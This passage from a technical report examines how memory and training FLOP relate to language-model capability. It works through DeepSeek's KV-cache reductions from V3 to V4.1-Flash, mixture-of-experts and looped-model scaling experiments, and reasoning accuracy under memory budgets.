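V3 avoids this limit with multi-head latent attention. Each layer compresses a token's 7,168 numbers into a "latent" vector of 512, from which all 128 heads can derive their own keys and values. The cache holds these 512 numbers and another 64 that encode the token's position. Storing 576 numbers in each of 61 layers, at two bytes per number, takes the 70,272 bytes per token shown in the table. The calculation omits the factor of 2 for keys and values because both come from the same vector.

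The chip doesn't even have to reconstruct the keys. A score is the product of a query, a fixed matrix and the stored vector, and the order of multiplication makes no difference to the result. The software can multiply the query by the matrix once and then compare it directly with every stored vector. The same trick works for the values. Every vector the chip reads therefore serves 128 heads:

- Each head performs 576 multiplications and additions for the score and 512 for the weighted sum, or 2 × (576 + 512) = 2,176 operations.
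- All 128 heads together perform 278,528 operations.
- The chip reads 576 numbers at two bytes each, or 1,152 bytes.

The intensity is 278,528 ÷ 1,152, or about 242 operations per byte, 15 times that of Llama 3.1 405B. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) attributes this high intensity to the same features: a single stored vector, used as both key and value, and many query heads.

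DeepSeek's software documentation, *A Deep-Dive Into the New Flash MLA Kernel* (2025), supports the calculation. It rounds the intensity to twice the number of heads, or 256, and compares this with an H800, a version of the H100 with the same memory bandwidth. Under heavy load the H800 slows to about 865 trillion operations per second, which puts its ridge point at 258. DeepSeek's engineers class the attention step as compute-bound. The exact intensity of 242 is just below the ridge point, so the chip reaches its arithmetic and bandwidth limits at almost the same time. The measured speed of 660 trillion operations per second fits this. At 242 operations per byte, the chip must read about 2.7 TB/s to reach that speed, so it was using roughly 76% of its practical arithmetic speed and 81% of its bandwidth.

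The higher intensity comes partly from doing more arithmetic and partly from reading less data. The table shows the attention work for one new token in a session of 131,072 tokens, and how long a single H100 would take to do it at peak speed.

| Model | Cache read | Time to read it | Operations | Time to perform them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68 GB | 20 ms | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 ms |
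| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.2 GB | 2.7 ms | 2.2 trillion | 2.3 ms |

V3 performs 2.2 trillion attention operations, twice as many as Llama and 30 times the 74 billion that V3 performs with its weights. Attention takes more operations than the weights once the context exceeds about 4,400 tokens. At short contexts, V3 holds 18 times as many bytes per operation as Llama. With one full session each, counting weights and cache, V3 holds 0.30 bytes per operation and Llama 0.25. An MoE model therefore does not always need far more memory per operation than a dense model.

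The small size of V3's cache also depends on how an operator divides the work among chips. Many services split the heads of each layer over several chips (tensor parallelism). With eight chips, each can hold one of Llama's eight key-value heads, but every head in V3 needs the whole latent vector, so each chip must hold a copy, as Meng (2026) points out in *GQLA*. Eight copies take up 562 kilobytes per token, more than Llama's 516. Each chip would also have only 16 heads to apply to the vector, so the intensity would fall to about 30. Meng proposes a variant that can run with either a compact latent cache or a larger one that splits over chips.

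Hazy Research (2025), a group at Stanford, measured DeepSeek's software in such a split, with 16 heads on an H100 and four new tokens processed at once. The software reached 144 trillion operations per second, compared with 660 trillion in DeepSeek's tests. The number of heads explains only part of this gap. The batch also had four prompts of very unequal length, and the chip read 1.2 TB/s, so it was far from both its computing and memory bandwidth limits. DeepSeek avoids the problem in its own service by keeping all 128 heads on each chip.

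### Storing less or only reading less

Since V3, DeepSeek has reduced the cache much further. Some of its changes reduce the bytes stored, which leaves room for more sessions. Others reduce only the bytes read for each new token, which makes the service faster but frees no memory.

DeepSeek-V3.2 made one change of each kind. It doubled the maximum context from 64K to 128K tokens, and according to DeepSeek's *A Deep Dive Into The Flash MLA FP8 Decoding Kernel on Hopper* (2025), a single request of that length would have needed 9.4 GB at two bytes per number. DeepSeek therefore moved to an 8-bit cache, which stores fewer bytes. V3.2 also introduced sparse attention, in which a small component called an indexer quickly scores every earlier token and the layer attends only to those with the highest scores. This reduces reading and arithmetic, but the cached data for all earlier tokens must stay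 in memory because the next token may need a different selection. The indexer also adds keys of its own. Because sparse attention cuts operations with little change in the bytes held, it raises the ratio of memory to arithmetic again.

The two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) store less because they merge tokens. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash 284 billion. Most of their layers alternate between two kinds of attention:

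- One kind merges the cache entries of every four tokens into a single entry, a weighted average whose weights the model learns. An indexer then picks the 1,024 best entries in Pro or 512 in Flash.
- The other kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all of them.

Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens unmerged. At a context of one million tokens, Pro's cache is 10% the size of V3.2's, and Flash's is 7%. The Flash figure can be checked against its layer settings. In the less heavily merged layers, each entry covers four tokens and takes about 576 bytes plus 64 for the indexer, or 160 bytes per token per layer. The more heavily merged layers need 4.5 bytes. With about 20 layers of each kind, the total is roughly 3,500 bytes per token, or 3.5 GB for a million tokens. For each new token, the chip reads only about an eighth of this, mostly the indexer's keys.

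V4.1-Flash followed in September 2026, and DeepSeek reports that its cache takes 890 bytes per token. Only four of the model's 40 layers store a long-range cache, and 34 others reuse their entries. Three of the four keep one entry for every two tokens and the fourth keeps one per token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry has 512 numbers at four bits, or 256 bytes. Scaling factors add 32 bytes and the indexer's key adds 68, for a total of 356 bytes per entry, and 2.5 × 356 is 890. The latest tokens, which have not yet been merged, add a few megabytes per session regardless of its length. Sharing between layers reduces the bytes stored but not the bytes read, because every layer still has to fetch the entries it attends to.

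In this overview, the figures for V3.2 and V4 are estimates from the layer settings and the published percentages.

| Model | Cache per token | Session of 131,072 tokens | Changes that cut bytes stored | Changes that cut only bytes read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 70,272 bytes | 9.2 GB | latent vector | none |
| V3.2 | about 50,000 bytes | 6.6 GB | 8-bit cache | selecting tokens |
| V4-Pro | about 4,900 bytes | 0.6 GB | merging tokens | selecting merged entries |
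| V4-Flash | about 3,500 bytes | 0.5 GB | merging tokens | selecting merged entries |
| V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.12 GB | merging, sharing between layers, 4-bit cache | selecting entries |

The weights have not shrunk as much as the caches. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network, compared with V3's 671 billion, and another 196 billion in a lookup table that the system can read from ordinary server memory. At one byte per parameter, the caches of about 4,700 full sessions would take up as much memory as the main network's weights, compared with 73 sessions for V3. For V4.1-Flash, the weights are again the main demand on HBM unless the service is very busy or the contexts are far longer.

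The cache per token fell by a factor of 79 between V3 and V4.1-Flash, while the models improved according to DeepSeek's own tests. V4.1-Flash outperforms V4-Flash with a quarter of its cache. A small cache therefore doesn't imply a weak model. These figures all come from one developer, so they show how small a cache can be in 2026 but not its typical size.

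## Training experiments that hold FLOP or memory fixed

Several research groups have tried to separate the effects of memory and training FLOP by training many small models on the same data, holding one fixed and varying the other. They mostly count parameters rather than bytes, which makes no difference if all the models store their weights at the same precision.

These experiments measure quality mainly by loss. During testing, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A loss that is 0.03 lower means the model typically gave the right token about 3% more probability.

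### More experts at the same training FLOP

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained MoE models at five budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ operations. Within each budget they varied the total number of parameters and the fraction that were active, from 100% (a dense model) down to 2%. A model with fewer active parameters needs fewer operations per token, so it could train on more tokens within the same budget. They do not state how many models they trained.

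At every budget, the best achievable loss fell as the active fraction shrank, down to 2%. The best models had more total parameters and fewer active ones. So at equal training FLOP, the model that took up more memory was better, provided the researchers were free to choose its size. But at any given active fraction, loss rose again beyond a certain size because the budget no longer allowed training on enough tokens.

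The picture changes under a memory limit. With the total number of parameters fixed, there was a best active fraction, and models on either side of it did worse. Below about 500 million parameters, dense models were best at most budgets. Larger models favoured smaller active fractions, while larger budgets favoured larger ones. (The paper's closing summary has the effect of the budget the other way round, but two more detailed passages agree on this direction.)

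Abnar and colleagues also found that loss predicted performance on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, whatever the active fraction. But on reading comprehension tests such as SQuAD and CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, denser models made fewer errors than sparser ones with the same loss. They suggest this is because a sparse model does less arithmetic on each token it reads. They cite a similar result from Jelassi and colleagues, who compared models of equal total size and found that MoE models kept up with dense ones at memorizing but fell behind at complex reasoning.

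If sparse models lack arithmetic per token, longer answers should help them. Abnar and colleagues tested this by prompting existing models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family to answer school maths problems at different lengths. All the models improved with length, and the MoE model gained more per word than would be expected of a dense model with as many active parameters. But they tested only one MoE model.

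### A scaling law with both quantities

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained over 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. Each token went to just one expert per layer, and each expert was as large as the feed-forward network of a dense model. Adding experts therefore raised the total number of parameters without changing the number of active ones. From these runs they derived a formula for the loss:

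loss = a × Ê^δ × N^(α + γ ln Ê) + b × Ê^ω × D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant c, about 1.364, is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. Ê is the number of experts E, adjusted at low and high values. It starts at about 2 for a dense model, because the first few experts bring overhead as well as benefits, and it never exceeds 290, because very large numbers of experts bring little further benefit. The other letters are constants fitted to the runs.

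For any given number of experts the formula becomes much simpler:

loss = m ÷ N^μ + n ÷ D^ν + 1.364

| Experts | m | μ | n | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 30.36 | 0.1817 | 53.98 | 0.1965 |
| 4 | 24.85 | 0.1731 | 87.70 | 0.2192 |
| 8 | 21.83 | 0.1676 | 119.9 | 0.2338 |
| 32 | 16.54 | 0.1557 | 234.7 | 0.2652 |

The first term falls as active parameters increase, and the second falls as training tokens increase. With more experts, μ shrinks and ν grows, so an MoE model gains less than a dense one from extra active parameters and more from extra data. On 30 runs that Ludziejewski and colleagues left out of the fit, the formula was typically off by 0.004.

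One model in the study has 321 million active parameters, four experts and 774 million parameters in total. Training it on 8 billion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The first term of the loss is 24.85 ÷ (3.21 × 10⁸)^0.1731, which equals 0.837. The second is 87.70 ÷ (8 × 10⁹)^0.2192, which equals 0.592. Adding the constant gives a loss of 2.793.

Doubling the number of experts to eight raises total parameters by 78%, to 1.38 billion, but leaves active parameters, tokens and training FLOP unchanged. The two terms become 0.819 and 0.580, so the extra memory lowers the loss by 0.030, to 2.763.

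With four experts again and memory fixed, doubling the tokens to 16 billion also doubles training FLOP. The first term stays at 0.837 and the second falls to 0.508, for a loss of 2.709. This improvement of 0.083 is nearly three times the gain from adding four more experts. About 26% more tokens would have been enough to match that gain.

The next table compares five models with 321 million active parameters each. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained all five combinations, so applying the formula to them requires no extrapolation.

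| Experts | Total parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 321 million | 16 billion | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.762 |
| 4 | 774 million | 8 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.793 |
| 4 | 774 million | 16 billion | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.709 |
| 8 | 1.38 billion | 8 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.763 |
| 32 | 5.0 billion | 8 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.702 |

Neither training FLOP nor memory ranks these models correctly by loss. The dense model used more training FLOP than the model with 32 experts, but its loss is 0.060 higher. The model with eight experts needs more memory than either model with four, but its loss is 0.054 higher than that of the four-expert model trained on 16 billion tokens. The dense model and the model with eight experts have almost the same loss, although the dense model used twice the training FLOP and the eight-expert model has over four times as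 many parameters.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) fits a second formula to MoE models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. Its results for the same two changes are similar to the first formula's, with improvements of 0.034 for the extra experts and 0.105 for the extra tokens.

The advantage of adding tokens over adding experts shrinks as training gets longer, because each doubling of tokens brings less. In the formula of Ludziejewski and colleagues, doubling the experts helps as much as doubling the tokens at around 350 billion tokens, or over 1,000 per active parameter. That is far outside the range of their runs, and they warn that such formulas become unreliable there. But developers do train small models for that long. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. For such models, memory may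 matter more relative to training FLOP than the example suggests.

The formula also gives q, the size factor in the qs inequality. For the 32-expert model in the table, q is about 2.6, roughly half the 5 that Adhinarayanan and Jayasena assumed for V3, which has the same active fraction.

### More FLOP in the same memory

Developers can apply more operations to a model of fixed size by training it on more tokens, using more of its parameters for each token, or running each token through the same layers several times.

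Li, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, tried the first two. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion, and measured their loss in bits per character on text unlike the training data. In one series of MoE models, all with 2.15 billion parameters, they varied only the tokens and the share of parameters active for each token:

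| Share of parameters active | Tokens | Training FLOP | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 114 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.5235 |
| 19% | 114 billion | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.5013 |
| 51% | 114 billion | 8.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.4950 |
| 19% | 309 billion | 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.4872 |

All four models use the same amount of memory, yet their losses fell steadily as training FLOP rose. Raising the share of parameters used per token from 9% to 19% brought more than three quarters of the total gain from raising it to 51%, and further increases helped very little. Beyond 19%, training on more tokens was a better use of additional FLOP.

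The third way is called looping. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, studied models in which each token passes through the middle layers several times, while the first two layers and the last two run once. With R passes, training FLOP becomes

6 × (active parameters + (R − 1) × parameters in the looped layers) × tokens

while the number of stored parameters doesn't change. At Meta, Chen and colleagues varied four settings: 0.3 to 1.0 billion active parameters, 100 to 500 billion tokens, 1 to 16 experts, and 1 to 8 passes.

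The first few extra passes lowered the loss considerably and later ones did little. To describe this, Chen and colleagues replace the active parameters in the scaling law with a larger "effective" number:

effective parameters = active parameters + κ₁ × looped parameters × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/κ₂))

The last factor approaches 1 as R grows, so looping can never add more than κ₁ times the looped parameters. For dense models, they fitted the formula to runs with up to eight passes and used it to predict the loss with 16, with a typical error of 0.009. A formula that counted every pass as new parameters was off by 0.26, so repeating a layer is worth less than storing a new one.

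Looping helps MoE models more, because the router can send a token to different experts on each pass. So κ₁ and κ₂ in the formula grow as the share of active parameters shrinks.

Chen and colleagues used their law to find the best design for a budget of 5 × 10²¹ operations and a given amount of memory, with weights stored in 4 bits:

| Memory for weights | Active parameters | Experts | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
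| 3 GB | 1.0 billion | 8 | 2 |
| 10 GB | 1.6 billion | 16 | 1 |

Reusing layers is predicted to work better when memory is tight, and storing more experts and running each layer once when memory is ample. These predictions count only the memory used by the weights. A model that reuses layers may also need a larger KV cache, because each pass can produce new keys and values.

For a practical test, the same researchers trained a looped MoE model with 1.3 billion parameters and an ordinary one with 2.9 billion, using about 1.5 × 10²² operations for each. The table shows some of the scores, with the looped model running four passes.

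| Test | Looped, 1.3 billion | Not looped, 2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 31.5 | 29.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.2 | 46.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 27.1 | 39.8 |
| Average of 14 tests | 46.7 | 50.2 |

With less than half the memory, the looped model scored about as well on reasoning but far worse on factual knowledge. This fits the earlier finding that extra experts help more with memorizing than with reasoning. If the smaller memory caused the knowledge gap, then whether memory or training FLOP is the better proxy would depend on the ability, with memory tracking knowledge more closely than reasoning. But the looped model also trained on only about 3 trillion tokens, against 6 trillion for the other, so it had fewer chances to learn facts. The experiment cannot separate the effect of less memory from that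 of fewer tokens.

It also used about 1.5 times as many operations per token when answering. Users can change the number of passes after training, and increasing it from one to five raised the looped model's average score from 36.6 to 46.9. Weight memory and training FLOP were the same in both cases, so neither proxy reflects the difference. Part of the gain is because the model learned to work with several passes and is at a disadvantage with only one.

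### Equal memory and equal FLOP

Ludziejewski and colleagues held both training FLOP and memory fixed when they compared a dense model with two MoE models, all with about 1.1 billion total parameters. At any given FLOP budget, the MoE models trained on more tokens because they had fewer active parameters. The table shows the three models after about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations each, with losses calculated from the researchers' formula.

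| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.1 billion | 12 billion | 2.619 |
| 2 experts | 709 million | 18.7 billion | 2.608 |
| 4 experts | 426 million | 31 billion | 2.601 |

The MoE models also reached a lower loss than the dense model in the actual runs, across a range of budgets. This is surprising because MoE models have a reputation for wasting memory. Here they performed slightly better at the same size, needed 36% and 61% fewer operations per token, and had smaller KV caches because their layers were fewer and narrower. By the formula, the cache of the four-expert model is less than half the size of the dense model's.

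The advantage is small and does not last. If training continued, the dense model would catch up with the four-expert model after roughly 45 billion tokens, according to the formula, although the differences around that point are no larger than its error. At fixed memory, more training FLOP eventually favours the dense design. The best number of experts therefore depends on both the budget and the memory, as Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated for three common types of hardware:

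| Training FLOP | 24 GB (one gaming card) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

The calculation assumes two bytes per number and a KV cache for 16,000 tokens, so a 24 GB card holds fewer than 12 billion parameters. With 10²³ operations, a developer can use every parameter for every token and still train on plenty of data, so leaving most parameters idle would be wasteful. On eight H100s, the same budget is too small to train a dense model that fills the memory, and adding experts uses the remaining memory. However, the largest runs in the study took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the bottom row is an extrapolation by a factor of nearly 2,000.

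Li and colleagues used up to ten times that budget. They first searched for a good MoE design, then fixed total parameters and training FLOP and varied the share of active parameters. Models with 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters performed best with about 20% of their parameters active. The table compares those MoE models with dense ones of the same size.

| Model | Tokens | Training FLOP | Bits per character |
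|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, dense | 65 billion | 0.9 × 10²¹ | 0.4921 |
| 2 billion, MoE | 299 billion | 0.9 × 10²¹ | 0.4857 |
| 2 billion, dense | 114 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 0.4808 |
| 7 billion, dense | 68 billion | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 0.4736 |
| 7 billion, MoE | 316 billion | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 0.4543 |
| 7 billion, dense | 130 billion | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 0.4594 |

At both sizes, the MoE model beat the dense model with equal training FLOP. The gap was larger at 7 billion parameters, partly because that dense model was trained on only 10.5 tokens per parameter, about half of what researchers usually consider sufficient. But the MoE model also beat the second dense model, which was trained with nearly twice the FLOP and on 20 tokens per parameter.

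The MoE models still had the advantage of 4.6 times as many training tokens. To remove it, Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter MoE model on the dense model's 68 billion tokens, repeated between four and five times. Its loss rose to 0.4590 bits per character, still well below the dense model's 0.4736. So two models with the same memory, training FLOP and data can differ in quality because one has a better design.

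Repeating data lowered scores on some tests. After a short round of fine-tuning, the MoE model trained on fresh data scored 32.9% on MMLU, and the one trained on repeated data scored 24.6%, which is no better than guessing among four answers. The only dense model for which Li and colleagues published these test scores had nearly twice the training FLOP, so the comparison at equal training FLOP relies on loss alone. Over all 16 tests, that dense model averages 20.9, against 22.0 for the MoE model with fresh data and 20.5 for the one with repeated data.

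Li and colleagues' finding that the best active fraction stays at 20% appears to contradict Abnar and colleagues, who found that it changes with model size. Li and colleagues attribute the conflict to their own better-tuned designs and longer training. But they also tripled size and budget together. In the earlier study, the best active fraction fell as models grew and rose as the budget grew, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

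### What a real cluster can deliver

All these comparisons treat two training runs as equally demanding if they need the same number of operations. But chips never reach their peak speed, and how close they come depends on the model. Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon point out that two designs with the same predicted quality can differ several-fold in training speed. Very sparse models train slowly because their experts fill more chips, which increases network traffic and leaves arithmetic units idle, as it does in inference.

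When only operations are limited, their scaling law has no best level of sparsity. Loss keeps falling as a model uses a smaller share of its parameters per token, down to the sparsest models they had fitted the law to. For example, with a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ operations, the law predicts the lowest loss for a model that uses only 1.5% of its parameters for each token. But they found that four servers with NVIDIA's B200 chips could not train that model in five days. With less than about 4% of parameters active, the cluster was too slow to complete that many operations in time.

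Sarkar and colleagues therefore combined the scaling law with a hardware model that estimates how fast a cluster can train each design and excludes designs that do not fit in the cluster's memory. On the same four servers, the best design now uses a larger share of its parameters. Its predicted loss is 0.031 lower than that of the 1.5% design, which would train on too few tokens in five days. This difference is about as large as the improvement from the four extra experts in the worked example. In test runs with up to 250 billion total parameters, the ranking of the designs also reversed when they were compared at equal hardware time instead of equal training FLOP.

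More stored parameters lower the loss at equal training FLOP, but they can also affect quality by reducing the training FLOP a cluster delivers.

### Small models, and loss instead of capability

Chen and colleagues trained each of their two models with 1.5 × 10²² operations, the most in any of the matched comparisons. DeepSeek-V3 took about 250 times as many. V3 also sends each token to several small experts, whereas Ludziejewski and colleagues used at most 32 large experts and sent each token to one. They expect small experts to make MoE models look even better, and the formula of Sarkar and colleagues predicts the same, but neither group has tested this at V3's scale.

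Formulas fitted to one range of designs can also predict poorly outside it. Abnar and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their runs but left out the sparsest models, which had an active fraction of 2%. The law explained 99% of the variation in the runs it was fitted to but only 68% in the models left out. V3's active fraction is 3%, close to that of the omitted models.

It is harder to know what a given difference in loss means for capability. Most of the gains from extra experts in these studies are between 0.01 and 0.1, and nobody has established how much such a gain adds to the abilities that regulators worry about, such as finding security flaws in software. Models with equal losses can also have different abilities, as the reading tests showed. The models are too weak for the most relevant tests. The best 7-billion-parameter model of Li and colleagues solved fewer than 2% of the programming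 problems in one benchmark and 16% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. The losses were also all measured before the reinforcement learning that turns a language model into a reasoning model. That step adds training FLOP but no parameters.

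## Reasoning experiments under a memory budget

An operator can choose how much memory a trained model gets for each problem. If accuracy rises with that memory, then memory accounts for some capability that training FLOP does not. Several groups have tested this on small open models, mostly with competition maths, programming tasks and science questions.

### Longer chains and more attempts

An operator can let the model write a longer chain of reasoning, or let it attempt the same problem several times and pick one of the answers. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call these sequential and parallel scaling, and they write that the best mix depends on the model and the difficulty of the task. Both use memory:

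total memory = weights + attempts × tokens per attempt × cache per token

Researchers often set the chain length by "budget forcing". If the model produces its end marker too early, the software replaces the marker with the word "Wait". When the chain reaches the limit, the software makes the model output its answer. The simplest way to choose among the answers from several attempts is a majority vote.

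The formula assumes that all attempts run at the same time, but they can also run one after another. According to *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has 27.5 GB of 16-bit weights, and a chain of 30,000 tokens adds 4.6 GB of cache. Running sixteen such attempts at once would take 101 GB, more than an 80 GB A100 can hold. Running them one after another takes only 32 GB, and the vote is just as good. At the speed Kim and colleagues measured on an A100, about 44 tokens per second, all sixteen would take around three hours in sequence.

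A single long chain is harder to divide up, but the software can still fetch part of its cache from slower memory. A shortage of HBM therefore usually slows the model down. It limits what the model can solve only if the operator has to choose a smaller model, round the weights more coarsely or delete part of the cache.

### One budget divided between weights and cache

Kim and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, in over 1,700 combinations of model size, weight precision, chain length, number of attempts and cache compression. The models answered problems from AIME25, an American maths competition, and difficult biology, physics and chemistry questions from GPQA-Diamond.

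The table shows two pairs of settings for AIME25 that need almost the same memory. (A gigabyte here is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a billion.)

| Model | Weights | Chain in tokens | Cache | Total | Better of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, 8-bit | 1.93 GB | 6,000 | 0.64 GB | 2.57 GB | yes |
| 0.6 billion, 8-bit | 0.71 GB | 18,000 | 1.92 GB | 2.63 GB | no |
| 4 billion, 4-bit | 2.49 GB | 10,000 | 1.37 GB | 3.86 GB | yes |
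| 1.7 billion, 8-bit | 1.93 GB | 18,000 | 1.92 GB | 3.85 GB | no |

With a memory budget of about 3.9 GB, the larger model with the shorter chain was more accurate than the smaller model with the longer one. It is also faster, because the chip reads less data. For one user, the chip must read about 34 TB of weights and cache in total to write the larger model's 10,000 tokens, compared with about 56 TB for the smaller model's 18,000.

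This looks like a limit on what the smaller model can solve, but memory isn't necessarily the cause. If Alibaba trained both models on the same amount of text, the one with 4 billion parameters also took about 2.4 times as much training FLOP. Training FLOP and the size of the weights would then each predict the winner in both pairs, but total memory would not, because it is practically equal.

The pattern changed at about 4.2 GB of weights, the size of the 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. From that size up, longer chains were the better use of memory until accuracy stopped rising. With more than 10 GB in total, the best settings all used chains of over 20,000 tokens. When all attempts ran at once, majority voting was also a good use of memory only for models with more than about 4.2 GB of weights. Longer chains raised accuracy without changing training FLOP, so training FLOP doesn't measure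 this gain. But longer chains also take more arithmetic, so the gain alone doesn't show that memory was responsible.

Quantization gives a cleaner test because it saves memory without changing training FLOP. On the maths benchmark AIME25, 4-bit weights reduced accuracy by more than the models could regain by using the freed memory for longer reasoning chains. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, 4-bit weights were usually the best choice.

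Even for maths, size in bytes does not rank the models reliably. On AIME25, the 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits (18.0 GB of weights) was a worse choice than the 14-billion model at 8 bits (15.5 GB) or the 8-billion model at 16 bits (15.3 GB). It is the largest of the three in bytes and presumably used the most training FLOP, so ranking by either measure would have wrongly put it first.

The best division of memory also depends on how many sessions run at once, because they share the weights. With 16 sessions, the smallest model was never the best choice, and models with 8 and 14 billion parameters became competitive at 1 to 4 GB per session.

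### Memory traffic as the cost

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, count the bytes a chip reads instead of the bytes it holds. Their cost of an answer is

cost = operations + ridge point × bytes read from the cache

The ridge point converts bytes into the number of operations the chip could have performed in the time it takes to move them. The formula leaves out weight reads because it assumes large batches.

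Earlier studies of longer reasoning counted only operations, not memory, which made small models seem to need fewer resources than they do. The table shows why, using the cache sizes that Kim and colleagues list for Qwen3.

| Model and chain | Operations with the weights | Cache read |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, 8,000 tokens | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 5.2 TB |
| 4 billion, 24,000 tokens | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 42 TB |
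| 4 billion, 9,000 tokens | 0.7 × 10¹⁴ | 6.0 TB |

The small model can write about three times as many tokens as the 14-billion-parameter model with the same number of operations. But its cache per token is only 10% smaller, and cache reading grows with the square of the chain's length. NVIDIA's B200 has a ridge point of about 290 operations per byte, so reading the 5.2 TB of cache for an 8,000-token chain from the larger model takes as long as 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, seven times the work with the weights. If cache reading is included, 8,000 tokens from the larger model take about as long as 9,000 from the smaller one.

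Sadhukhan and colleagues applied their formula to Qwen3 models on AIME24, AIME25 and 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Up to about 14 billion parameters, using a larger model was a better use of resources than generating longer chains or making more attempts. Above that size, the reverse was true. For a second family, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was 7 billion. Choosing models this way reached the same accuracy with as little as a third of the resources.

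These results concern the resources a model uses, and measuring them in bytes instead of operations does not change its accuracy at a given chain length. The 4-billion-parameter model can still write 24,000 tokens if its operator provides the resources.

Another experiment suggests how far extra money or time can make up for a shortage of bandwidth. Sadhukhan and colleagues gave the models sparse attention, which reduces the bytes read but not the bytes stored. At a low cost limit, this raised the share of AIME24 problems solved by 50 to 60 percentage points. At a high limit the advantage was only about 5 points, so models that read the whole cache had nearly caught up. Even 5 points may overstate the advantage, because the researchers picked the best cache setting for each problem after seeing the results, which a real service couldn't do.

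### Deleting part of the cache

Cache deletion separates the effect of memory from that of arithmetic better than longer chains do, because the model can write just as many tokens while holding fewer of them. In *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression*, Łańcucki, Staniszewski and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to mark cache entries for deletion. Each marked entry stays in the cache for another 256 tokens so that later tokens can still pick up its information. For the same number of tokens, accuracy hardly changed with a quarter of the cache, so most of the cache contributed little to the answers. With an eighth of the cache, accuracy fell by about 3.5 points on average.

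Łańcucki and colleagues then used the savings for longer chains and more attempts. For the same number of cache entries read, average accuracy rose by 11.5 points on AIME 2024, 8.3 on LiveCodeBench, 5.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 2.3 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems the models already handled well. A LiveCodeBench task counted as solved if any attempt passed, so that figure does not reflect the difficulty of picking the right attempt. The gains came from the additional tokens, since the compressed models were no better than the originals at equal length. An operator could also generate those tokens with an original model, but would need more time or have to run fewer simultaneous sessions.

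Much smaller caches do reduce accuracy. In *ReasonAlloc*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. They compared two ways of choosing which cache entries to keep. The existing R-KV method keeps entries that receive much attention and differ from the others, and gives every layer and head the same space. ReasonAlloc gives more space to the layers and heads that use it most. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

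| Entries kept | Memory for the cache | R-KV | ReasonAlloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 17 MB | 51.8% | 61.4% |
| 2,048 | 268 MB | 82.8% | 89.4% |
| all | grows with the chain | 89.2% | 89.2% |

A model cannot recover deleted entries by working longer, so the low scores at 128 entries reflect a limit on what it can solve. Avoiding that limit takes little memory, since even 2,048 entries take up less than 2% as much space as the model's 16 GB of weights. An operator would go down to 128 entries only to fit more sessions in memory.

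*Gossamer* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a chip design from Duke University and Intel, makes this trade between accuracy and the number of sessions explicit by keeping the cache at a constant size. Whenever space runs out, it deletes, merges or compresses the least useful entry. The paper tests this method on three reasoning models. With room for 256 entries, the largest model, QwQ-32B, solved 55.0% of MATH-500 problems, nearly twice as many as with R-KV. With larger caches, all methods approached the accuracy of the full cache. Scores on AIME 2024 were more sensitive to cache size than those on MATH-500, so harder problems may need more memory.

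In a simulation, the design processed up to 16.7 times as many tokens per second as a system with a full cache. For QwQ-32B, most of the speed-up came from fitting more sessions in memory. Nobody has built the chip, but the comparison suggests that beyond a modest cache, extra memory mainly allows more sessions.

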